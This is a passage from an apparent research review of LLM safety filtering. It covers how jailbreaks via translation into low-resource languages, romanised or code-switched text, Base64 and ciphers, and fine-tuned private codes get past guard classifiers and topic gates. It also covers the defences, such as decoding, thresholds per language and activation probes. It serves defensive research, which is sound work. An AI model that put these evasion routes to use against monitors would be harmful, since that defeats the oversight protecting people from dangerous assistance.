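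This variation matters because attackers can choose the disguise that least reduces the model's ability. For a defender, the smallest reduction among the disguises that get past the safeguards therefore matters more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues also expected attackers to develop new disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, had already studied this cost more broadly. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. They defined the tax as

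(baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered. Attacks in which another language model rewrote the question could cut accuracy on maths by as much as 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance cost very little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it cost, so an effective attack isn't necessarily an expensive one.

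They also found that larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Anthropic, found the opposite with Claude models. It tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five science benchmarks. On average, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think as long as possible. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 averaged 87.3% while jailbroken, higher than Opus 4 scored without any disguise in the earlier test.

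The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Even a very capable model can't recover a crucial detail that a rewritten question has lost, but a cipher keeps every detail, and stronger models are better at decoding it. Most of the disguises in this section, apart from decomposition, also leave the original question recoverable, so the newer result is probably the better guide to them.

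Jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on harder tasks. They lowered Opus 4.6's score from 89.9% to 87.8% on a benchmark that mostly tests recall of facts, and from 97.0% to 73.2% on one about multi-step DNA cloning. In a preliminary test with a version of the model trained not to refuse, nine jailbreaks reduced performance on long biology tasks by an average of 40%. A loss that large would be an obstacle to a serious project, but Zhu and colleagues had adapted the attacks to agents fairly crudely and expected that a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the model's ability.

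Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, but some do with little loss of accuracy. One, which falsely claimed that the request was for official biosecurity work, evaded the classifier on 84% of harmful test prompts for two of the three protected models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded it on 92% to 100% of prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. This attack doesn't disguise the topic, because it adds optimised text before the question and leaves the question unchanged. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the capability lost through jailbreaking when they argue that a model is safe to release.

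Decomposition has a different drawback, which is that the attacker has to combine the answers himself or with a weaker model. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question made results worse when the model would have answered it whole, but improved them substantially when the model would have refused. On 50 dangerous multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5's success rate was 1.3% when it was asked directly, 18.7% under the best of four jailbreaks, and 50.6% under an improved decomposition attack.

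### Red teaming ChatGPT agent

Before launching ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI let outside experts attack its biology safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute began with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The testers had inside information that real attackers lack, including OpenAI's policy text, as in the later tests of GPT-5.6.

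FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the product. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which overcame some layers of defence but not all. OpenAI's own 16 biosafety red teamers made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed.

These tests measured the performance of the whole pipeline. OpenAI didn't publish the topic gate's classifications of the attacks, so the results don't show how often the failure occurred at the gate. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure, but this isn't a measurement of the gate.

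OpenAI considered whether users could collect harmless information over several sessions and combine it into something dangerous, which is called a decomposition attack. It judged the risk low because ChatGPT agent had helped novices little in two one-hour quizzes about creating dangerous biological agents. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. These results are weak evidence about decomposition attacks because OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, and because novices working for an hour may do much worse than someone who knows how to divide a dangerous task and has weeks to do it.

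## Why do some languages slip past the gate?

An attacker can translate a harmful request without otherwise disguising it. Anyone who reads Zulu or Somali would recognise the subject at once, but a classifier trained mostly on English may not. Translation can expose two separate weaknesses. The answering model may refuse harmful requests less often in some languages (a refusal gap), and the gate may flag fewer of them (a recognition gap). These gaps are easy to confuse but need different repairs. A provider could train its model to refuse equally well in every language and still have a gate that rarely escalates a question in Somali.

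Both gaps are usually worst in low-resource languages, which have little text for training models and classifiers. Ordinary speakers of these languages encounter the gaps even when they aren't trying to evade anything.

### The refusal gap in 2023

The best-known early results concern refusals. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Human annotators judged that GPT-4 had engaged with 1% of the instructions in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu.

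The paper's headline success rate of 79% is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who gets four tries. Measured the same way, the rate was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the answers were neither refusals nor real help, because GPT-4 often produced nonsense or just translated the request.

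In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used native speakers rather than machine translation to translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, creating the MultiJail test set. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the prompts in English, 4.3% in three high-resource languages and 14.9% in three low-resource ones. GPT-4's rates, in the same order, were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. When the researchers added a well-known English jailbreak, GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the other languages.

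Neither study tested a separate gate.

### Refusals in newer models

Plain translation now works much less well against the strongest models. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, wrote harmful and harmless prompts around local scenarios in ten African languages, with English versions for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored how safely other models handled them:

| Model | African languages | English |
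|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The judge is from the same family as the top model, which may have helped that model a little, but human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels in each of three languages. The gap has almost closed for GPT-5.6 Luna but is still very wide for the small open models. This matters for cost routers because they may send a question that looks easy to one of these small models.

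Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Single translated prompts drew harmful answers less than 10% of the time from every model except DeepSeek-V3, which reached 17% in isiZulu. Conversations over several turns succeeded far more often, but most often in English, averaging 73% compared with 46% in isiXhosa. Native speakers who rewrote the prompts and adapted to the replies raised the isiXhosa figure to 58%. Marx and Dunaiski credit better translation, but success in English, which needed no translation, also rose by 15 points, so much of the gain probably came from adapting to the replies.

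Some models are least safe in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of 16 models on MultiJail. 22 of the configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. GPT models more often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

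A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that a model didn't understand the question. Azime and colleagues found many responses that were harmless only because they were garbled or incomplete. *TukaBench* (2026), another test in African languages, warns that Igbo and Amharic could look safer than Swahili for this reason. This protection is accidental and will disappear as models learn the languages better. But understanding a language doesn't have to make a model less safe. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests and still resisted most attacks.

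### What guard models fail to recognise

The recognition gap has closed much less. Azime and colleagues also asked guard models to label each prompt safe or unsafe. Nearly half had an F1 score of 53% or lower in the African languages. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.) General-purpose models mostly did better, and one open model adapted to African languages reached 90.6%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, which is a worse fault in a gate than flagging harmless ones, as the other guards tended to do.

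In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an output monitor. They gave each model a conversation and a written safety policy and asked whether the assistant had broken the policy. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97% when everything was in English, 85% when the conversation was in an African language, and 78% when both the conversation and the policy were. For the 120-billion-parameter version, the figures were 95%, 81% and 52%, so a larger guard isn't necessarily more consistent across languages. Across a selection of models, 24% of the judgements in Swahili were wrong, compared with 44% in Nyanja.

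*SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards flag very little outside English, which keeps their precision high and makes their accuracy look good even though their recall collapses.

Code-switching, or mixing languages within one message, affects some guards more than others. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) found that Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 77% on MultiJail but 56% on code-switched prompts, while Llama Guard 3 scored about the same on both. Mixed text can be easier for a guard than fully translated text. In *PolyGuard* (2025), which is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 61% in English, 59% on mixed text and 52% on fully translated text. The effect was also small in *Going PLACES* (2026), which collected prompts for image generators from people in the Global South. Only about 2% of the prompts passed a safety filter in their mixed form but triggered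 it after translation into English.

Changing the alphabet can matter more than mixing languages. Many people write Bangla (Bengali) in Latin letters, especially online. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, produced each of 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of Bangla with English, Hindi or Urdu. They reported the share of unsafe prompts that each guard passed as safe, from which recall follows:

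| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 40% | 48% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 65% | 40% |
| IndicGuard | 70% | 68% | 37% |

IndicGuard is built for Indian languages, but it missed almost two thirds of the unsafe prompts written in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on Latin letters than on Bangla script, but its recall was poor throughout. Software generated the mixed and romanised versions of the prompts without human checks, so messages written by people might give somewhat different results.

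The same experiment shows how the two gaps combine. Without a filter, six answering models complied with an average of 36% of the more serious requests in Bangla script and 34% in Latin letters. With IndicGuard filtering requests first, compliance fell to 17% in Bangla script but only to 23% in Latin letters. The filter prevented about half of the harmful answers in Bangla script and a third in Latin letters, although the models' average compliance without it was nearly the same in both.

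The models differed widely around that average. Command A+ complied less with romanised requests, apparently because it often didn't understand them, while GPT-4.1 mini's compliance rose from 44% to 53%. A recognition gap is most dangerous with a model like GPT-4.1 mini, which can understand the requests the filter misses.

These studies tested classifiers that detect harm. A topic gate has an easier task, so its recall in low-resource languages could well be higher than these figures, but a provider would have to measure it.

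### Why recognition varies by language

The most obvious cause is a shortage of labelled harmful text. Guard developers train mainly on English and a few other widely used languages, and they often fill the gaps with machine translation. A guard trained on translations learns how an English speaker's request looks in Bangla, which may differ from what a Bangladeshi user would write. The hardest prompts in Kabir and colleagues' tests came from a collection based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. On average, six general-purpose models assigned the right severity to only 9% of these prompts.

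Uneven tokenisation probably contributes too. Developers choose a model's tokens largely by how often strings of letters occur in its training text, so a common English word may be one token while a Somali word is split into several. The classifier then has to work out the word's meaning from tokens that were rare in its training. Longer token sequences can also exceed a small classifier's input limit. There is little direct evidence on safety. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested models that judge answers about images, says only that tokenisation likely contributes to differences between languages.

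A classifier can transfer what it learned in English only if the underlying model represents a sentence and its translation similarly. This alignment is weaker for some languages and subjects. Zhang and colleagues separated the general difficulty of a language from the extra difficulty of particular prompts. Large extra difficulty was more common for prompts about theft and weapons than for those about abstract subjects such as discrimination, which fits earlier evidence that words for physical things align less well across languages. Zhang and colleagues tested the models that answer prompts, so it is an inference that gates have the same problem.

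Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on Bangla script alone. Its average F1 over four severity levels was 87% on Bangla script but 39% on the same words written in Latin letters. Unfamiliar spelling and tokens were therefore enough to cause a large failure, even without any difference in culture or vocabulary.

### One threshold, two recalls

Even a gate that has learned something useful about a language can miss most requests in it if the threshold is wrong. In this invented example, a provider tunes a biology gate on mostly English traffic and applies the same threshold to every language. Scores for biology and for other subjects each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gate scores biology requests lower in language B than in English, and the two right-hand columns each show a possible reason.

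| | English | B: all scores are lower | B: only biology scores are lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, biology | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Average score, other subjects | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Recall at the shared threshold of 1.36 | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| False positives at the shared threshold | 9% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Threshold needed for 95% recall | 1.36 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| False positives at that threshold | 9% | 9% | 51% |

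If language B supplies 2% of the biology requests, recall over all traffic is still 94.3%, so the overall figure barely reveals the problem.

If all scores are lower in language B, the gate still separates biology from other subjects as well as it does in English, so the provider can restore recall by lowering the threshold, without extra false positives. If only the biology scores are lower, they overlap more with the scores for other subjects. Lowering the threshold enough to restore recall then escalates half of all harmless requests, so the provider needs a better gate.

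One real product, Google Model Armor, seems to have had a badly placed threshold. *SEA-Guard* (2026) tested it on prompts about seven Southeast Asian countries. An unsafe prompt scored higher than a safe one about 69% of the time, so the scores contained some information about safety. But the product flagged almost nothing, and its F1 was 0.5%. The prompts were about local subjects, so culture as well as language may have affected the scores.

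### Setting thresholds by language

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested separate thresholds by language on a low-compute classifier that sorts news by topic in 16 languages. The threshold determines which topics count as plausible for an article. If exactly one topic is plausible, the system assigns it. Otherwise, a person decides. The aim was for the true topic to be among the plausible ones 90% of the time.

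A shared threshold met this target on average, at 90.2%, but reached only 77.5% in Somali. Separate thresholds brought every language within about one point of the target. They also raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%, while the share for all languages together rose from 6.6% to 10.1%.

One or two hundred labelled examples per language were enough. A gate would need examples of what it should flag, and with 100 of those, a recall of 95% could be measured with a standard error of about two percentage points. Collecting that many is feasible for dozens of languages. But the examples must resemble real traffic. When Vangala and Vangala calibrated a second classifier on one official portion of a tweet collection and tested it on another, the rate for Moroccan Arabic fell to 80%. Attacks would probably differ even more from the calibration sample.

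Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the language, which is harder for low-resource languages and for romanised or mixed text. If the system misidentifies romanised Bangla as English, it applies the wrong threshold. To be safe, the gate could use the lowest threshold among all plausible languages, but it would then escalate more inputs.

### Translating first, or training on more languages

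A provider can also translate non-English requests into English before classifying them. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that detects the language, sends English text straight to the safety classifier and translates everything else first, handling mixed-language messages piece by piece. Azime and colleagues' results suggest that this could help, since most guards did better on the English versions of the same prompts. Those English versions were the originals, though, so the comparison doesn't account for translation errors.

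Translation loses meaning, sometimes including the part that makes a request harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that one MultiJail prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a prompt about warming a car. Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop the Malawian language Tumbuka because its machine translations scored close to zero for quality. If the answering model understands a language better than the translator does, translation can hide the harm in a request that the model will still answer. The language detector is also a routing step, and text it wrongly labels as English skips translation.

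Translation adds cost and delay to every non-English request, including the harmless ones. In the earlier example, a cascade cost 20% as much as running the strong check on everything. If half the traffic needs translating and each translation costs 20% as much as a strong check, that figure rises to 30%.

Training the gate on more languages adds almost no computation to each request. Kabir and colleagues' classifier has 237 million parameters, and after training on all three forms of Bangla it missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any of them. The miss rate would probably be higher in real traffic, because 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts were customer complaints built from templates, which are easy to tell apart from dangerous requests. Azime and colleagues' 270-million-parameter guard for African languages is perhaps better evidence, since their data included both safe and unsafe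 prompts for each scenario. It performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger.

Extra training can shift errors from one language to another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open guard model, describes training runs that could catch more harm in English while wrongly flagging more harmless text in other languages. Abdullahi and colleagues found that two multilingual guards missed more violations in English than in African languages. Closing the refusal gap involves a similar trade-off. Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on safety examples it had generated in several languages. This reduced unsafe answers but made the model less useful.

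### Escalating unfamiliar languages

The quickest remedy is to send any language the gate can't reliably read to the strong check. Vangala and Vangala's results on tweets show the risk of relying only on a gate's scores in those languages. On Oromo, which the classifier had never seen, it still labeled 9% of tweets by itself under a shared threshold, and only a third of those labels were right, no better than guessing among three options. A threshold set for Oromo sent 97% of the tweets to a person, nearly the same as escalating the whole language.

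If such languages make up 1% of traffic, sending all of that traffic to the strong check increases the share of requests that reach it by at most one percentage point. This helps only if the strong check can read the language. In Azime and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose models were often much better than the guards. That is encouraging for monitors built on large reasoning models, but the provider still has to test its own monitor.

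The objection is that this treats people as suspects because of the language they speak. They would wait longer for answers, and more of them would be wrongly blocked. At the error rates from the earlier comparison of blocking rules, a cascade wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests in English, while sending every Somali request to the strong check would wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. The strong check may also make more mistakes in Somali. When Azime and colleagues tested models as judges, Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to judge 10.8% of safe prompts in African languages and 3.4% in English, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked none.

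Defenders of escalation can reply that a second check isn't a refusal, and that weak checking harms these speakers too. In 2023, Bengali speakers who put MultiJail's prompts to ChatGPT would have received unsafe answers 28% of the time, including to questions about self-harm. The reply is convincing if the provider measures wrongful blocks in each language and keeps them close to the English rate. Vangala and Vangala recommend treating a high escalation rate as a reason to collect training data, which would make the extra checks temporary. The reply doesn't work for a safety fallback that acts directly on the gate's verdict, because escalating a whole language would then give all its speakers a less capable model, whatever they asked.

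## Why do encoded inputs slip past the gate?

An attacker can also encode an ordinary English request, for example by replacing every letter with a number. A large model may have learned the code from examples in its training text, while the small gate in front of it may not have. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) calls the underlying problem resource asymmetry: a guard has to use less computation than the model it protects, since otherwise the provider could use the guard as the main model.

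An encoding helps the attacker only if the model can decode it and the gate can't. The gate scores the request as usual if both can decode it, and if neither can, the model responds with nonsense or a request for clarification. A new model that can decode more encodings than the last one therefore gives attackers more usable encodings, unless the provider also improves the gate.

### A greeting in Base64

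Base64 is a standard way to write computer data using only letters, digits and two symbols. Email programs use it to send attachments as text. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so "Hi!" becomes "SGkh" in three steps:

1. The computer stores the three characters as 72, 105 and 33, which in binary are 01001000 01101001 00100001.
2. Base64 regroups these 24 bits into four sixes, 010010 000110 100100 100001, or 18, 6, 36 and 33.
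3. It looks up each number in a fixed list that starts with A for 0, which gives S, G, k and h.

"Hi!" is "SGkh" in Base64. Putting a space before it shifts all the bits and produces "IEhpIQ==", where none of the original four characters keeps its place. A classifier therefore can't learn Base64 by memorising one spelling for each word.

| Component | Input | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Small topic gate | "SGkh" | Low score, because the string resembles no topic it has learned |
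| Answering model | "SGkh" | Decodes the greeting and returns it |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | Can detect a greeting if the model has decoded one |
| Output classifier | "Hello!" | Scores the reply normally |

The gate's low score is correct here, since a greeting needs no further checks. But an encoded question about growing viruses would probably get a low score too, so the monitor behind the gate would never run. If the attacker also has the model answer in Base64, the output classifier has the same problem as the gate.

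### The 2023 experiments

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why a model's own refusals can fail on encoded text. Developers first train a model on a huge, varied collection of text, then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The model can learn to follow Base64 instructions in the first stage without learning to refuse harmful ones in the second. The paper calls this mismatched generalization.

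"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports a test of Base64 encoding on 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 of the prompts and Claude v1.3 to 12, compared with one and none in plain English. When only the request was encoded, the numbers fell to three and none. Writing the answer in plain text apparently helped the models detect that it was harmful. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only one fully encoded prompt, but 29 of its other responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't decode the text.

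Wei and colleagues concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model. A gate that uses little compute has the same weakness as one of their examples, a filter that can't decode Base64 and so can't flag a harmful request written in it.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held whole conversations in cipher. They told the model which cipher to use, explained how it worked and gave a few enciphered examples of unsafe answers. In a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, GPT-4 gave sensible answers 94% of the time and GPT-3.5 never did. When they wrote letters as numeric ASCII codes, both models could often reply, and on questions about crime GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 68% of the time and GPT-3.5 37%.

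The cipher may not have caused most of those failures. When Yuan and colleagues only pretended to use a cipher while writing in ordinary English, GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers 71% of the time. When they kept the unsafe examples but didn't mention ciphers, the rate was 1%, so the role-play seems to have mattered a lot. This difference matters for a gate because it can read the pretend cipher but may not be able to read the real one. Both studies measured the models' refusals and didn't test a separate gate.

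### Newer models and guards

The simplest codes now rarely work on small open models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Base64 attacks succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, and ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, never did. Removing the vowels from the request worked better, reaching 9% on Llama 3 8B. These figures don't separate refusals from failures to decode. English without vowels is fairly easy to read, so the Base64 and ROT13 attacks may have failed partly because the small models couldn't decode them.

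That protection is unreliable for the strongest models. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its accuracy under jailbreaks that were mainly ciphers, so it could clearly decode many of them.

Guards can do very badly on the same codes. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu et al., 2025) tested Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters and is large for a gate. It caught 82% of unsafe prompts in their original form, but only 4.8% in a Caesar cipher and 2.5% in Base64. A cascade that used this guard as its gate would therefore miss more than 97% of harmful Base64 requests.

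Real users try disguises like these too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the Chinese technology company Sangfor ran on live traffic from April to June 2026. The threats that got past it included requests written in mathematical symbols and in classical Chinese.

### Standard encodings and invented codes

A provider can prepare for a standard encoding by decoding it before classification. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a lightweight guard with a Base64 decoder caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts in a test. At the same threshold, it caught none of 60 prompts that disguised a request by rearranging its structure, so the decoder helped only with the attack its developers had anticipated.

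Yang and colleagues combined decoding with fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. Their system tries decoding the input as Base64 and with every Caesar shift, then passes the decoded text to Llama Guard. Recall rose to 98.7% on Base64 and 84.9% on the Caesar cipher. Across ten kinds of attack, decoding alone raised average recall from 58% to 76%, fine-tuning alone raised it to 92%, and the two together raised it to 94%.

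The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret. The training examples were all unsafe and many were encoded, while the harmless test prompts were all in plain English. The guard could therefore have learned to call any encoded text unsafe, and the test wouldn't have revealed it. The same underlying requests also appeared in training and testing under different disguises, and Yang and colleagues didn't test any disguise that was absent from training.

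A guard can miss harmful requests when their encoding differs even slightly from one it trained on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports tests of a guard on Russian requests transformed as if someone had typed them with the wrong keyboard layout. An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of the harmful ones, although it had trained on a substitution that differed only in how it treated a few letters. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after the developers matched the two substitutions and rebalanced the training data. They made other changes at the same time, so the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement.

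Attackers can also invent a code. A gate can try all 25 Caesar shifts, but not all of the about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet. A codebreaking program can use letter frequencies to solve a long message in such a cipher, but a one-line request has few letters to count. If the user explained the code in an earlier message, a gate needs the whole conversation to have the key, and it must also be capable enough to apply it.

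Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. An attacker can use this service to teach the model a private cipher, so the key doesn't appear in the conversation. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reproduced such attacks with seven ciphers on Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's moderation service, a small text classifier, caught at most 0.2% of the harmful prompts in any of the ciphers.

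### A theoretical limit on fast filters

Better training can't remove this weakness in every case. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can detect all harmful prompts.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A standard one asks for

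r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, a solver has to square r again and again, t times in a row. Someone who knows them can take a shortcut. As a toy example, let r = 2, t = 10 and n = 55. Squaring ten times, and keeping only the remainder after division by 55 each time, gives 16. A person who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 24 and get the same answer with less work. With realistic numbers the shortcut saves an enormous amount of time.

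In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the attacker can generate an innocent-looking prompt with these bits in place of the usual randomness. The protected model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, and decrypts and obeys the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

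If a gate can't distinguish encoded attacks from innocent prompts, it will flag both at almost the same rate. A gate that escalates 10% of innocent prompts would then escalate only about 10% of the attacks, and changing the threshold wouldn't help.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter uses much less computation than the model.
- When checking a prompt, the filter has no access to the model's internals.
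- Innocent prompts vary enough to hide the random bits.

The proof also shows only that a vulnerable model can exist. The model it uses is built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed artificial.

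The theorem is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't predict how many real attacks a particular gate will miss or show that any current model would obey such a prompt. It also doesn't cover a monitor that uses as much computation as the model, but in a cascade that monitor runs only if the faster gate escalates the request.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about filtering answers that holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. In that proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult. That could be true of a business plan with hidden consequences, but we can conclude little from the proof about instructions that any trained chemist would recognise as dangerous.

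### Odd-looking text as a warning

A gate can flag a message as unusual without decoding it. Ordinary English averages around four characters per token, while encoded text splits into shorter tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses this average as a filter and reports that it identifies Base64 with 99.4% to 99.8% accuracy. The model has to tokenise its input anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

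Other measures of strangeness are less reliable. Yang and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It flagged 29% of their jailbreaks and 27% of harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished the two. Filters that count characters per token could flag ordinary text in low-resource languages, which also breaks into short tokens.

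Programmers also paste encoded data into chats for innocent reasons, and guards trained to catch disguised text can flag harmless requests. The guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* wrongly flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests in Russian and 13.9% of those its developers had altered. When the developers changed the training data to reduce one kind of error on disguised text, the other kind repeatedly got worse. A 13.9% false positive rate is tolerable for a gate that only escalates requests to a stronger check, provided that check can decode the text.

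Some codes look like ordinary text. Two of the seven ciphers in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* hid the message in lines of harmless verse. A 2024 version of Claude Sonnet, instructed to watch for ciphers, caught every harmful prompt in the five ciphers that produced visible gibberish or numbers, but caught 81% in one verse cipher and 46% in the other. It may therefore have achieved its perfect scores by noticing the encryption rather than by reading the messages.

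### Checking the answer

If the model replies in plain English, an output classifier can score the reply without decoding the request. Attackers therefore often ask for an encoded reply too, but the provider can decode standard encodings before checking the reply. If the code is explained in the conversation, an exchange classifier receives both the explanation and the reply.

Even an encoded answer can reveal the attack, because Cunningham and colleagues trained their input classifiers to block text that resembles a cipher. This helps only if a classifier checks the answer regardless of how the gate scored the request. If the answer is checked only when the gate flags the request, the encoded request avoids both checks.

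### Using the model's own interpretation

An activation probe avoids much of the gap in ability because it doesn't have to decode anything. If the model identifies an encoded message as being about viruses, its activations must contain that information, and the probe may be able to detect it. Probes also need little compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

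*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) tested this idea with five ciphers that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read. At first, a probe ranked harmful text above harmless text only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, without changing the probe, the figure rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the probe's 99.9% on plain text. The early failure would matter little in practice, because a model can't give useful help with a request it can't read.

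The fine-tuning study also found good transfer to new ciphers, but only when the probe had trained on other ciphers. That probe caught 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful prompts in three ciphers absent from its training data, one of them from an unfamiliar family. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it greatly.

These results seem to conflict, since He and colleagues didn't have to retrain their probe. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. He and colleagues measured how well the probe ranked harmful text above harmless text, while the other study measured accuracy at a threshold. A cipher that lowers every score, as an unfamiliar language can, would reduce accuracy at the threshold but wouldn't affect the ranking. The models and probes also differed. A provider would be wise to include several ciphers when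 it trains the probe and sets the threshold.

### How well probes transfer to unfamiliar text

Probes can fail on new text even without a cipher. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on similar examples, but a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a set it hadn't been trained on.

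Wang and colleagues traced this to superficial cues. They replaced the harmful part of each question with something innocent, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the new questions, but usually classified them as harmless once the researchers also rephrased them. A simple program that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful questions are phrased more than what makes them harmful.

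More varied training seems to help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On the same Llama model, the probe ranked HarmBench prompts above harmless ones 81% of the time, which shows that the activations contained useful information about unfamiliar prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 29%, which depends on a threshold.

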